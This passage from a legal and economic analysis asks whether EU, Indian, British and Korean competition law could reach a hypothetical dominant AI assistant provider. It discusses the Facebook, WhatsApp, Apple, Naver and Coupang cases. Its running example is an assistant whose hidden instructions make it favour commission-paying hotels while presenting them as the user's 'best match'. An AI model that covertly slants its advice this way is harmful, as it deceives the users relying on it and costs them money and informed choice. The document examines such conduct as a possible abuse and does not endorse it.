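| Test | Question for the authority | Likely answer for Provider A |
|---|---|---|
| Strict causation | Could Provider A have imposed the condition without dominance? | Its small rival does, so the case probably fails |
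| Competitive choice | Would effective competition have given users a version that takes less data? | Possibly, if enough users want one and the rival is only copying Provider A |
| Legal link | Does Provider A's power make its users' consent less free? | Probably to some extent, though less than at Facebook |
| Effects on competition | Do the combined data make Provider A harder to challenge? | Only if they noticeably improve its assistant or its advertising |

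The competitive-choice test seems the most sensible for exploitation, because it is about what users lost through the lack of competition, but it is also demanding. Suppose the other rival, with 20% of users, never reads anyone's email and has advertised this for two years. If hardly anyone has moved to it, Provider A can argue that users don't mind the condition and that the market already offers an alternative. The authority would need evidence that people stayed for another reason, such as to avoid losing two years of stored conversations.

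### What the EU Court of Justice decided

The main case was still open in Düsseldorf. In 2021 the judges there asked the EU Court of Justice whether a competition authority may find that a company has breached the GDPR, and whether people can freely consent to data processing by a dominant firm. The Court's Grand Chamber answered on 4 July 2023 in case C-252/21. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces the ruling on its page *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023).

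A competition authority may find that a dominant firm's terms breach the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that access to personal data had become an important part of competition between digital companies, so ignoring data protection rules would make competition law less effective. It said that whether a firm complies with the GDPR may, depending on the circumstances, be a "vital clue" to whether its conduct is abusive. A breach therefore does not automatically prove an abuse, and a company can cite its compliance as evidence in its favour.

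The Court also requires the competition authority to cooperate with privacy regulators. The authority must check whether a regulator or a court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot contradict that ruling on the GDPR, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If a regulator is still investigating, or the authority suspects a breach on which nobody has ruled, it must consult the regulator. It may go ahead if the regulator has no objection or does not reply within a reasonable time. The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German federal, Hamburg and Irish regulators in autumn 2018. None was investigating similar facts, and none objected. The Court said the authority appeared to have met its duty to cooperate.

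The Court held that a network's dominance does not by itself invalidate its users' consent to data processing. But dominance is an important factor in deciding whether consent was free, because users may be unable to refuse without losing something they need, and the company must prove that it was free. Users must be able to refuse particular kinds of processing that the service does not need and still use the service. The company may have to offer them an equivalent version without that processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The Court also thought it appropriate for users to be able to consent separately to the processing of off-Facebook data. If they cannot, the national court must presume that their consent was not free.

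The judgment left much unsettled for exploitation cases. The Court did not rule on the imposed-extension theory or the causation dispute, which it had not been asked about. To describe how an authority identifies an abuse, it used a formula from an exclusion case about conduct that hinders competition, although it added that the GDPR can also help in assessing the consequences for consumers. It did not say when data terms become "unfair trading conditions" under Article 102(a).

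The Bundeskartellamt had also based its decision on German law. Brook and Eben (2023), in *Another Missed Opportunity?*, criticise the Court for not clarifying how EU competition law relates to national laws. The article *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* argues that the same reasoning could nevertheless apply to the European Commission. That seems right for the GDPR, because the Court framed its answer around abuse under Article 102. An EU decision that relied only on the lack of choice would have less precedent to support it.

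The Düsseldorf case could now resume, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *CJEU decision in Facebook proceeding*, but Meta, Facebook's owner, was already negotiating with the authority over changes to its account settings. Meta later withdrew its appeal, and in October 2024 the authority closed the case, which its *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook* lists as concluded. No German court gave a final judgment on the abuse, so the provisional ruling of 2020 is still the fullest judicial account of why Facebook's terms were exploitative.

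### India's WhatsApp case

In 2021 WhatsApp introduced a privacy policy that provided for sharing Indian users' data with other Meta companies, and users had to accept it to keep using the app. India's Competition Act forbids dominant firms from imposing unfair conditions, in wording close to that of Article 102(a). In November 2024 the Competition Commission of India fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, then about $25 million, and banned WhatsApp for five years from sharing user data with Meta for advertising.

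Meta and WhatsApp appealed to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal, which ruled in November 2025. The tribunal agreed that WhatsApp had imposed unfair conditions on its users and that sharing data across platforms had strengthened Meta's position in online display advertising, according to The Hitavada's *Will comply with CCI directions on data sharing, WhatsApp tells SC*. It kept the fine and lifted the five-year ban. In December it clarified that users must be able to opt out of all data sharing, whether for advertising or anything else, as Republic World's *Can't play with right to privacy* reports.

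WhatsApp and Meta appealed to the Supreme Court, and Lokmat Times (2026) reports that the Competition Commission cross-appealed against part of the tribunal's decision. At a hearing on 3 February 2026, Chief Justice Surya Kant rejected the idea that users had agreed to the policy. "What is the choice?" he asked, as quoted in the Deccan Chronicle's *SC pulls up WhatsApp, Meta over user data sharing*. The judges called the policy a "decent way" of stealing private data, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC comes down heavily on WhatsApp and Meta*, and threatened to dismiss the companies' appeal unless they promised not to share the data.

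Later that month WhatsApp told the court that it would follow the tribunal's directions by 16 March. The court then dismissed the companies' requests for interim relief, but the main appeals remained pending. The judges' remarks indicate their mood but are not rulings on the law.

The appeal tribunal's ruling is more useful because it accepted that a free service had exploited its users through its data terms, and it replaced the ban with a choice for users. This is close to the German theory of 2020, but the German order required Facebook to obtain consent before it combined users' data, while the Indian one lets WhatsApp share data until a user objects. Because many people never change a default setting, the Indian arrangement will probably lead to far more data sharing.

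As in Germany, the case combined a finding about users with one about competition, here in advertising. Neither case shows that data terms would be abusive if they harmed only users, not competition.

The Supreme Court judges also spoke of "silent customers", according to The Week's *Supreme Court to hear Meta, WhatsApp privacy policy case* (2026). They meant people who are unorganised, depend on digital services, and do not understand what sharing their data implies. This description would fit many users of AI assistants. Such customers may get little protection from a remedy that works only for people who find the opt-out and understand what it does.

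### The British class action against Meta

Private claimants have tried the same theory in the United Kingdom, where the Competition Act 1998 repeats the EU ban on unfair prices and trading conditions. In *Gormsen v Meta*, the competition law scholar Liza Lovdahl Gormsen is seeking more than £2 billion for some 45 million Facebook users. She argues that Facebook abused its dominance by requiring users to give it their off-Facebook data as a condition of using the network.

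A claim for damages has to show what users lost, and the case nearly failed on this requirement. In February 2023 the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the specialist court that hears such claims, refused to let it proceed as it stood. The proposed calculation started from Facebook's profits, and the tribunal did not accept that Facebook's gain was a measure of its users' loss. Users can lose much more or much less than a company makes from their data. The tribunal gave Gormsen six months to produce a better method.

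Under the revised claim, Facebook would have had to pay users for their off-Facebook data in a competitive market, at a price that depended on how the two sides would have bargained. The tribunal certified this version to proceed as a class action in February 2024, but did not find that Meta had abused its position or that anyone should be paid.

A public authority can avoid much of this problem because it can prohibit unfair terms without calculating each person's loss. Assistant users seeking compensation would have to put a price on their conversations. That may be harder than pricing browsing data, which at least has an advertising market.

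### Conversations used for training and advertising

An assistant has to process a conversation to reply to it, but the provider does not have to use that conversation to train its next model or to choose advertisements. These further uses are probably people's main worry about assistants, and the Facebook precedent is weakest here.

Conversations with an assistant resemble the data people generate on Facebook itself. In questions and answers that accompanied its decision, the Bundeskartellamt (2019) accepted that an advertising-funded network has to process personal data and that users expect this. It left open whether terms allowing this could still breach data protection law and how competition law would apply to them. The Federal Court of Justice went further in Facebook's favour by treating those data as a reasonable exchange for the basic service. Provider A could make the same argument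 about conversations with its assistant.

The authority has some good replies. People ask assistants about symptoms, debts and marriages, often at length, and an expectation they formed on a social network may not extend to these conversations. The EU judgment also helps, because the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company can call processing necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to the service. Provider A can recommend a hotel in Lisbon without training a model on the request. The court was discussing off-Facebook data, but it was interpreting a general rule of the GDPR.

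The Court also held that linking a person's account to their visits to certain websites, such as those about health or dating, can count as processing sensitive data, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies. This is true even if the company wasn't looking for sensitive information. A person who describes an illness to an assistant reveals more than someone who visits a health website, so a provider that used those conversations for advertising would need a strong legal basis, most likely explicit consent.

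Training and advertising also differ in what a competitive market would offer. A model is hardly any worse if one person keeps their conversations out of training, but it might be noticeably worse if everyone did. A survey showing that most users would prefer to opt out therefore doesn't prove that a competitive provider could let them all do so and still supply the same assistant. A provider that lets one user opt out of advertising loses roughly the income from that user's ads, and it could charge the user a fee instead. The survey evidence that worked against Facebook would therefore be more convincing for advertising than for training.

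### Memory across services

The Facebook case fits most closely when an assistant's memory extends to the provider's other products, as in the version of Provider A that reads its users' email. An assistant that also uses information about the user's dentist appointments and unpaid bills is a more extensive service than one that works from the conversation alone. If users can have only the more extensive service, Provider A has imposed an extension in much the same sense as Facebook did.

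Under the German theory, Provider A could not defend itself by arguing that people like an assistant that remembers things, though many surely do, because the theory protects people who would refuse the extra service but cannot. A setting that turns off the connection to email would be a defence, as long as the assistant otherwise works as before. The dispute would then be about whether it does. For instance, if turning off the connection also erased the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, users would have to give up a feature they wanted in order to keep the assistant out of their email.

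It would be harder to show that users had no alternative. When the Federal Court of Justice ruled, over 90% of daily social network users were on Facebook, few of them also used other networks, and changing networks meant leaving friends behind. Somebody who dislikes Provider A's terms can immediately ask a rival assistant about hotels instead. The authority would have to rely on what people lose by switching, which could include the information an assistant has drawn from ten years of their email.

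### One consent for everything

Suppose new users of Provider A's assistant consent with one click to data processing for answering questions, training models, choosing advertisements and reading email. The EU judgment applies more directly to this than to anything else an assistant provider might do. Users must be able to refuse, purpose by purpose, any processing that the service does not need. Provider A would have to prove that those who agreed did so freely, and its dominance would count against it on that question.

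Provider A could respond with a paid version that does none of the extra processing. The Court allowed for an "appropriate" fee but did not say how to set one. Users would have a real choice if the fee were €2 a month, but most would be no better off than before if it were €50.

Invalid consent is only part of an abuse case. The rival with 10% would probably breach the GDPR too if it used the same button, and a privacy regulator could act against either company. To show an abuse, the competition authority would also have to establish one of the links discussed above, preferably with evidence that competition would have led Provider A to ask its users separately.

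### Why taking data and steering choices are different

None of this reaches the hotel scheme by itself, because Provider A needs only the city, dates and budget in the user's request to recommend the Miramar over the Alba. It could slant the answer just as well for a new user who had refused every optional use of their data and turned the memory off. An order like the German one would give that user full control over their data but would not change the recommendation.

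The two kinds of harm also arise at different moments. Facebook's users lost control of their data when the company collected and combined them. The Bundeskartellamt did not have to show that anyone saw a misleading advertisement or bought the wrong thing. For Provider A's users, any harm comes from an answer and depends on which hotels it leaves out. An authority can use the GDPR to judge how a company obtained and used personal data, but the GDPR sets no standard for how impartial a hotel recommendation must be.

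More data might make steering stronger, but the chatbots in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues persuaded people in a single sitting, without years of stored history.

The data precedents would help if Provider A used people's histories to steer them. For example, it might learn from old conversations that a user stops comparing prices after midnight, and wait until then to recommend its partner hotels. Consent under the GDPR must be informed and relate to specific purposes, and someone who agreed to "personalisation" has probably not agreed to this. An authority could treat the breach as evidence of abuse and order Provider A to stop using the histories. Its argument would be weaker if Provider A instead exploited a message in which the user had just said they were exhausted, because the assistant has to read that message to answer it.

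## Steering as an unfair trading condition

Because data protection law sets no standard for impartial advice, an authority that objects to the recommendations themselves has to show under Article 102(a) that Provider A imposes "unfair trading conditions" on its users. A usable test exists for when a condition is unfair, but it is much less clear whether slanted advice is a condition at all.

### How EU law judges unfair terms

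In BRT v SABAM (1974), the Court of Justice considered the rules of SABAM, a Belgian society that collected royalties for songwriters and other authors. Members had to assign it all their copyrights, including those in works they had not yet written, and it kept the rights for five years after a member left. The Court accepted that SABAM needed a large stock of rights to bargain with broadcasters and record companies, but said it could not demand more than was "absolutely necessary" for that purpose. Keeping the rights of members who had left might well exceed that limit.

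The Commission applied similar reasoning to packaging machines in its Tetra Pak II decision of 1991. Customers had to use only Tetra Pak's cartons, and even those who had bought a machine needed the company's consent to modify or resell it. Some of these terms also kept other carton makers out, so the case was partly about exclusion.

Duales System Deutschland ran the German recycling scheme behind the Green Dot logo. Manufacturers paid it a fee for every package that carried the logo, even if another company collected the package. In 2001 the Commission held that charging for a service the company had not provided was an abuse, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2009.

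The European Commission's *Case AT.40437* (2024), its decision against Apple over music streaming apps, gives the most complete statement of the test. A condition is unfair if a dominant firm imposes it on its trading partners, it harms them or third parties such as consumers, and it is unnecessary for a legitimate aim or goes further than that aim requires. The authority does not have to show any effect on rivals. It is enough that the condition worsens price, choice, quality or innovation for the people concerned.

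The Commission assembled this test from separate judgments and admits that the case law is "rather limited to date". Most of those judgments concerned businesses that had signed a contract and knew its terms, whereas users of a free assistant that secretly slants its advice do not know they are being steered.

### The separate test for unfair prices

The test for unfair prices comes from United Brands (1978). An authority first compares the price with the cost of supplying the product. If the difference is excessive, it asks whether the price is unfair "in itself or when compared to competing products". A claim that a free assistant is unfairly priced fails at the first step. If serving a user costs €4 a year and the user pays nothing, the price is €4 below cost.

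The authority could treat users' data or attention as the price, but it would then have to value them and decide how much was too much. It could also test whether the commission that hotels pay is excessive. That would protect hotels more than users, since a 5% commission might slant the answers as much as a 25% one.

Apple argued that the European Commission had to meet the United Brands test before it could call Apple's commission unfair. The Commission replied that the test applies only to prices, and took no position on whether Apple's commission was too high. An authority could likewise object to Provider A's slanted answers and secrecy without ruling on what hotels pay.

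### Apple's rules on music apps

Apple charged music services a 30% commission on subscriptions that people bought inside an iPhone or iPad app, falling to 15% after the first year. Most services passed this on by raising the monthly price in the app from €9.99 to €12.99. Apple also let people subscribe for €9.99 on the service's own website and use the subscription on their iPhone, and it charged nothing for this.

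Apple's rules barred the app from mentioning the lower price, naming the website, linking to it, or emailing instructions to a user who asked. Lawyers call these rules "anti-steering provisions" because they stopped developers from steering customers away from Apple's payment system.

Spotify complained to the Commission about Apple in 2019. Apple has its own music service, so the Commission first pursued the obvious theory that Apple was excluding rivals. It later dropped that theory, and its final decision in March 2024 relied entirely on harm to users. This makes the decision the closest EU precedent for a case against Provider A.

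The Commission's reasoning centres on informed choice. Price is one of the main things people consider when choosing a music service, and they are most interested in a paid subscription while using the app. Apple argued that users could learn about cheaper offers from websites, emails and price comparisons. The Commission replied that this information is less effective when it reaches people at another time, and that Apple would hardly have needed the rules if everyone already knew about the offers.

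The Commission found two kinds of harm, the first of which was financial. In July 2023, more than 1.4 million subscribers in the European Economic Area were paying the higher in-app prices. Apple objected that some of Deezer's family plans cost the same in the app as outside it, but the Commission calculated that about a million people would remain even if it excluded all Deezer subscribers.

The second harm was a worse service. Spotify stopped selling subscriptions in its iPhone app in 2016, and after that the app could not tell users where to buy one or what it cost. In 2018 Spotify ran experiments comparing new users given this restricted iPhone experience with others given the Android experience, where the app could send them to a payment page. Fewer people in the iPhone group subscribed. The published decision leaves out the exact results, but the Commission assumed a loss of 20% and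 called this conservative. Spotify was the complainant, so its experiments deserve some caution, although they have the same basic design as the audit of Provider A.

The Commission also held that it did not have to quantify the harm precisely, and that no minimum amount of harm is required for an abuse. But another passage refers to terms that are "appreciably" detrimental, which Provider A could cite if its users' losses were trivial.

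### Apple's objections and the appeal

Apple's main defence was that the rules protected its commission and stopped developers from using the App Store without paying for it. The Commission pointed out that Apple itself had chosen to let people buy subscriptions elsewhere free of commission, so users who did so were not evading anything. Apple was free to design its business model, but it could not claim that the model "requires the misinformation of the users".

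The Commission also did not accept that Apple needed the rules to finance the App Store. It reasoned that some well-informed users would still pay through Apple because it was convenient, and that losing some profit did not make the rules necessary. Apple said it could not work out the store's costs separately, and its own economist told the hearing that the 30% commission did not correspond exactly to investment in the store. Many developers paid no commission.

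Apple also argued that a term is unfair only if a firm could not have imposed it without dominance, and that the Commission should have compared Apple's terms with those of non-dominant firms. The Düsseldorf court had made a similar point in the Facebook case. The Commission answered that dominance matters because it lets a firm impose terms on partners who cannot avoid dealing with it, and that a dominant firm is not excused even if smaller firms use the same terms. The Commission relied on a 2003 judgment about shipping lines, in which the General Court held that conduct does not stop being abusive "merely because it is the standard practice in a particular sector".

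This would deprive Provider A of one of its best defences, that the rival with 10% of users also takes secret commissions. But it could be overturned on appeal. In United Brands, the Court of Justice recommended asking whether a firm had gained "trading benefits" it would not have gained under effective competition. The Commission treats this passage as applying only to excessive prices, but "trading benefits" could easily include the benefits of an unfair term.

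The fine was also unusual because most of it was a lump sum. The normal calculation, which starts from the commission Apple earned on music subscriptions, gave €34.2 million. The Commission added 20% because Apple had supplied incorrect information, which brought the amount to €41 million, about 0.01% of Apple's worldwide turnover. It then added €1.8 billion, explaining that the normal method missed the harm to people who had paid no commission, such as Spotify's users, and would not deter a company of Apple's size. An authority that based a fine on Provider A's hotel commissions might face the same problem.

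On 16 May 2024, Apple asked the General Court to annul the decision (*Apple and Apple Distribution International v Commission*, Official Journal, 2024). Hirst and Crofts reported in *Apple given November hearing in appeal against €1.8bn EU antitrust fine* (2026) that the court had provisionally set aside two days for a hearing at the end of November 2026. A judgment is therefore unlikely before 2027. Until the court rules, the three-part test is only the Commission's reading of the law.

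### Covert ranking as deception in South Korea

Apple hid cheaper offers by preventing other companies from telling users about them. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), South Korea's competition authority, has brought cases over conduct that is closer to an assistant's recommendations, because the companies controlled the rankings themselves.

The first concerned Naver, which runs the country's best-known search engine and a product comparison service. The KFTC found that between 2012 and 2020 Naver repeatedly changed its ranking algorithm to favour sellers on Smart Store, its own marketplace. It fined Naver 26.6 billion won (about $18 million) for abuse of dominance, on an exclusionary theory like that in Google Shopping, and for luring customers by deception, which Korean law prohibits even for non-dominant firms.

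The Seoul High Court upheld the fine in December 2022. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Loses Lawsuit to Cancel 26.6 Billion KRW Fine and Corrective Order*, the court reasoned that consumers expect a comparison service to give them the best results, and that Naver had acted against this expectation.

The Supreme Court overturned that judgment on 16 October 2025. The most detailed English summary, IFLR's *Naver Shopping Prevails in Supreme Court Appeal Regarding Alleged Search Algorithm Self-Preferencing*, comes from Naver's lawyers, but Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* gives a similar account of the abuse ruling. The court held that a dominant platform has no general duty to treat rivals equally, and that the KFTC had to prove concrete harm to competition. The KFTC had also relied on five of the dozens of changes to the algorithm. Companies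 adjust their algorithms all the time, so this selection did not prove that Naver intended to harm competition.

On deception, the court held that a company may rank products by its own values and business strategy without disclosing them to the public. A ranking can still be unlawful if it is deceptive and may interfere with consumers' rational choices. Naver had told users which factors it considered and let them sort by price or number of reviews. The court thought the average consumer would not treat Naver's default order alone as proof that a product was better.

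In November 2025 the Supreme Court also found that the KFTC had not shown that Naver broke the law by giving its own videos extra weight in video search. Deceptive inducement requires customers to mistake a product for one significantly better than its competitors, and there was no proof that viewers made this mistake about higher-ranked videos, as Digital Today reports. The shopping case returned to the Seoul High Court in April 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand*).

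The KFTC's case against the online retailer Coupang may have stronger evidence of deception. In 2024 the KFTC fined Coupang 162.8 billion won (about $109 million) for boosting the search rankings of its own-brand goods and other products it sold directly. The KFTC found that Coupang had artificially raised these products' scores and had employees write reviews of them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Files Lawsuit Against Fair Trade Commission's Fine*. This time the KFTC relied only on deceptive inducement, so it did not have to prove dominance. Prosecutors indicted Coupang in May 2025.

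Coupang says its ranking is a service that recommends fast, good and affordable products, and compares it to a supermarket displaying its own brand on a prominent shelf. At a hearing in June 2026, Coupang and the KFTC disagreed over whether a ranking should reflect the platform's business judgment or a product's objective quality (Lee, 2026, *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*). Each claimed that the Naver judgment supported its position. The lawsuit was still under way in late August (Financial News, 2026).

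Provider A would find it hard to rely on the facts that saved Naver. Provider A's assistant names one hotel without explaining the choice, and offers no button for sorting by price. A user can ask for a comparison table, but has little reason to after reading "the best match for you". That phrase also states that the hotel is better than the others, while a position in a list only implies it.

The Korean ban on deceptive inducement covers only luring a competitor's customers into dealing "with the business entity itself". Coupang sold the goods it promoted, but Provider A sends people to hotels that other companies own. The ban would fit better if users booked and paid inside the assistant.

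### Whether an answer is a trading condition

Suppose Provider A's terms of service included the clause "When you ask for a hotel, we may recommend one that pays us over a better one that does not." This would clearly be a trading condition. It is less clear whether the same rule is a trading condition when Provider A puts it in its assistant's instructions, where users cannot see it.

The best argument for treating the hidden rule as a trading condition is that it has the same effect as a published clause. It applies whenever someone asks for a hotel, and users can't negotiate it or switch it off. If only published terms counted, a provider could avoid Article 102(a) by hiding its rules, while a competitor that published the same rule would face more legal risk.

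Earlier cases give some support for this. The organisers of the 1998 World Cup in France sold many tickets only to people who could give an address in France. The European Commission treated this as an unfair trading condition for fans elsewhere, although it was a way of selling tickets rather than a clause in the ticket contract. In the Apple decision, the Commission considered how Apple interpreted and enforced the App Store rules as well as their text. Apple often changed its rules internally without publishing the changes.

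But both examples involved a requirement. Fans needed a French address, and developers had to remove a forbidden link or lose their place in the store. A hotel recommendation requires nothing of the user, who can ignore it. It is also part of the service itself. A restaurant customer who gets a bad meal can complain about the cooking, but would not normally call the meal an unfair term.

The Treaty's wording supports both a broad and a narrow reading. "Trading conditions" is fairly broad in English, as is the French *conditions de transaction*, while the German *Geschäftsbedingungen* usually means a business's standard terms. All the language versions have equal authority, so the German text does not settle the question, but Provider A's lawyers would certainly quote it.

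They would also argue that the rule does not determine any particular answer. In the audit, 64% of answers recommended something other than a partner hotel even when the commercial arrangement was on. A contract term normally applies every time, but here the authority would be relying on a tendency that shows up only over hundreds of answers.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a casino that weights its roulette wheel changes the terms of the game even if players sometimes win. The authority should define the condition as the provider's standing policy of favouring partners and concealing it, and use the assistant's answers as evidence of that policy, without claiming that a single bad recommendation is a trading condition.

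Requiring a standing policy also helps with Monti and de Streel's concern that Article 102(a) could start to look like consumer law. If every misleading statement by a dominant firm were an unfair trading condition, competition authorities would be policing advertisements and sales talk. The requirement would exclude isolated mistakes and the occasional overenthusiastic answer, but it would still overlap with consumer law because companies can also mislead people systematically.

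Competition law can reach a practice that another law, such as consumer law, already prohibits, though the authority still has to prove dominance and unfairness separately. In the Apple case, the Commission noted that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes fixed duties on large platforms, also prohibits anti-steering rules. It took this as support for calling Apple's rules unfair under Article 102.

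An authority could avoid the question in two ways. One is to treat Provider A's contracts with its partner hotels as the trading conditions. The Commission accepts that a term imposed on a business partner can be unfair to consumers who never signed it. It used this reasoning to protect iPhone users from Apple's rules for app developers. But those developers had no choice about accepting the rules, whereas hotels join Provider A's scheme to get more bookings, so it would be difficult to say that Provider A imposes the contract on them.

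The other way is to argue that steering is an abuse even if it does not fit any of the examples in Article 102. The Court of Justice held in Continental Can (1973) that the list is not exhaustive. This avoids the dispute about the word "condition", but it gives up the only developed test for this kind of exploitation. A court might reasonably ask how a company could have known that it was breaking the law.

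### Manipulation as an abuse in its own right

In *Are Dark Patterns Anticompetitive?* (2020), Day and Stemler argue that antitrust law should treat online manipulation itself as harm to competition. They distinguish ordinary persuasion from design that undermines people's ability to make rational choices, and argue that a platform can use such design to extract money, data and attention that it has not earned by offering something better. They were writing about US law, but their argument is in some ways easier to use in the EU, where an authority would not have to show that the users' loss also harmed rivals.

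Ezrachi and Stucke's warnings about digital butlers suggest a similar theory. People rely partly on advice to choose between products, so competition between sellers protects them less if one company controls that advice. For example, a cheaper hotel gains little from its lower price if the assistant never mentions the hotel.

Critics doubt that competition law is the right tool. Ohlhausen and Okuliar, in a 2015 article on privacy, argued that US authorities should generally deal with harm to individual consumers through consumer protection law and reserve antitrust for harm to competition. The same argument applies to manipulation. A small provider's assistant can deceive users as effectively as a dominant provider's, so the deception is not obviously a problem of market power.

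Korea's experience gives the critics some support. Wolters Kluwer describes a long debate about whether rules on unfair inducement belong in competition law at all, because they let the KFTC intervene without evidence of competitive harm. Authorities with a flexible idea of unfairness tend to use it, and Wolters Kluwer lists cases from 2025 about free golf trips for drinks wholesalers and cut-price newspaper bundles.

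The objection is strongest against a theory in which manipulation by a dominant firm is automatically an abuse. It is weaker if the authority must also show that Provider A imposed a policy that harmed users and was unnecessary. Manipulation is then only part of the case, explaining how the harm happened and why users could not protect themselves.

### Applying the test to Provider A

Provider A imposes its policy in the sense that it alone decides how its assistant ranks hotels, and users cannot ask for a version without commissions. But Apple controlled the only way to put a music app on an iPhone, and iPhone owners had already paid for an expensive device, whereas Provider A's users can open a rival assistant in a few seconds. The authority would have to argue that secrecy has the same effect as a lack of alternatives, because people do not look for a better adviser if they do not know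 that theirs is biased. This argument is plausible but new. App developers often found Apple's rules unclear, but they knew that the rules existed and had to accept them.

Harm to users depends on facts that the audit has not yet established. The audit found 120 extra recommendations of partner hotels in 1,000 answers. Suppose each replaced an equally good hotel that cost €25 less. The average recommended price would then rise by 120 × €25 / 1,000, or €3 a night. If half the users followed the advice, the average increase across all users would be €1.50 a night, but those who booked because of the scheme would each lose €25 a night. By comparison, most affected subscribers in the Apple case overpaid by €1 to €3 a month.

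If the partner hotels are equally cheap and suitable, the authority can argue only that users lost an informed choice. The Commission counted a loss of choice as harm in the Apple case, but some users there had also paid more or failed to get the subscription they wanted. The Commission has not yet shown that concealment alone would be enough.

Apple's case also differs from Provider A's because Apple stopped Spotify from telling people about its lower price. Apple itself did not have to advertise Spotify's website. Nobody is stopping the Alba from advertising, so an authority that blames Provider A for leaving the Alba out comes close to requiring a company to promote hotels that do not pay it. The authority would do better to focus on what the assistant does say, because calling the Miramar the best match makes a claim about every other hotel, including the Alba.

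Provider A would reply that the commissions pay for a free service. Offering a free assistant is a legitimate aim, and commissions are a common way to fund one. The authority would first ask whether the service needs the money. If the assistant earns €10 a year per user from other sources and costs €4 to serve, it could remain free without commissions. If it would make a loss without them, the defence is more serious, but Provider A would need accounts showing that loss. Apple could not produce such accounts for its App Store.

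Even then, the defence supports only the commission. Provider A could collect the same percentage from every hotel that takes a booking and rank them all on merit, or it could sell labelled advertisements beside the answer. Provider A might reply that these options would bring in less because hotels pay mainly for better placement. On the Commission's reasoning in the Apple case, lower profits would not make the slant necessary, though a court might be more sympathetic if Provider A would otherwise have to close the free service.

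The secrecy is even harder to justify. If users would stop following the recommendations once they knew about the payments, Provider A's income depends on keeping them uninformed. Otherwise, telling them would cost it almost nothing. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that users would more likely carry on as before, since warnings and labels made little difference to what people chose.

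That result would also limit what the authority gained by winning on secrecy alone. Provider A could add a sentence about commissions, keep favouring its partners, and lose few bookings. The authority would then have to show that the preference was unfair even when disclosed. The Apple decision would help much less with that, because users would have the information that Apple had kept from them.

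## Whether the economics supports intervention

Even if a court accepted that slanted advice can be an unfair trading condition, a case against Provider A might leave its users no better off. Economists can explain how a provider with market power profits from making a free service worse. It is less certain that more competition would improve the service, and an exploitation case depends heavily on whether it would.

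### Why a provider would make a free service worse

When the provider of a free assistant demands more data or sells more influence over its answers, it earns more per user but drives some users away. It stops when the users it would lose are worth more than the extra revenue. It reaches that point quickly if a rival offers something nearly as good, but without such a rival it can make the service much worse first.

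All this assumes that users notice. In the earlier market definition example, commissions raised revenue per user by 10%, and the provider broke even if it lost 14.3% of its usage. Suppose only 22% of users notice the change, about the share who reported any bias in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The provider then loses money only if more than about 65% of those who notice leave.

Customers cannot always tell how good a service is by using it. After a night at the Miramar hotel, a guest knows whether the bed was comfortable, but not whether the Alba hotel's was just as comfortable for €25 less. Economists call a product a "credence good" when customers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Honest providers gain little in such a market, because their answers look much like everyone else's. Privacy is similarly hard to judge, since people can read a provider's policy but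 cannot watch what it does with their conversations.

Concealment also weakens the link between manipulation and dominance. If hardly anyone notices a secret commission, taking one is profitable for a provider with 10% of users as well as for one with 60%.

### When better data help users and when they harm them

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, worked out when a platform that knows a lot about its users helps them and when it harms them. In their model, a single platform offers products to a single user, one at a time, and sets the prices. Each product is either good or worthless, and the user can find out which only by buying it. Only worthless products have faults, which eventually show, but some of these products are "glossy", meaning that they hide their faults for a while. The paper's examples include mobile games that let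 new players win early.

The user is fairly sophisticated. They know that glossy products exist, and they raise their opinion of a product by the right amount after each purchase without bad news. The platform charges whatever the user currently expects the product to be worth. AI gives the platform one advantage, the ability to tell from data on similar people which products are glossy at the start. The user does not realise this, so they draw no conclusions from what the platform chooses to offer.

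Suppose the user thinks the first product has a 60% chance of being good and the second has 58%. Without the extra data, the platform offers the first and switches if bad news arrives. With the data, it can see that the second is glossy and therefore worthless, but it may offer that one anyway because no bad news about it will arrive for some time. Until then, the user's opinion of the product will rise, and so will the price. The first product might disappoint the user much sooner.

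Whether a platform gains by steering users to glossy products, which look better than they are, depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, the platform earns more by guiding users to good products, and both sides benefit from its data. If it lasts, the platform's profit rises, but total welfare falls and users end up worse off than if the platform had no data about them. A wider choice of products can then increase the harm, because the platform is more likely to find a glossy one.

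Hotel rooms can have both kinds of fault. Guests notice a noisy room on the first night, so a provider that kept recommending noisy rooms would soon lose users' trust. Guests may never notice that a room is overpriced, because they don't see the cheaper alternative. The model covers hidden faults, not unseen alternatives, but the same reasoning suggests that a provider could exploit users for longer by steering them to decent, overpriced rooms than to noisy ones.

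An authority could not rest a case on this model alone. The model has only one platform, so it provides no evidence that rivals would help, although Acemoglu and colleagues suggest supporting new platforms, among other policies. The harm also depends on users not understanding what the platform knows. If they understood, they could treat any offer other than the product they already liked best as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could not use its data against them.

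### Why users give up data for nothing

In *Antitrust and Restrictions on Privacy in the Digital Economy*, Economides and Lianos (2020) argue that Google's search engine and Facebook destroyed a market for personal data by making the data a condition of using the service. In that market, people could have sold their data at different prices, or kept them. The argument holds even if users are perfectly informed.

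Their model describes each user by three amounts: what the service is worth to the user, what the user's data are worth to the company, and how much losing privacy harms the user. The table applies the model to three invented users of an assistant. The last three columns show how much better off each user is per year with the assistant than without it.

| User | Value of assistant | Value of data to provider | Cost of lost privacy | Provider requires data | No requirement, providers compete for data | No requirement, one provider buys data |
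|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | €30 | €20 | €10 | €20 | €40 | €15 |
| Ben | €10 | €20 | €15 | €0 | €15 | €5 |
| Carla | €30 | €10 | €20 | €10 | €30 | €15 |

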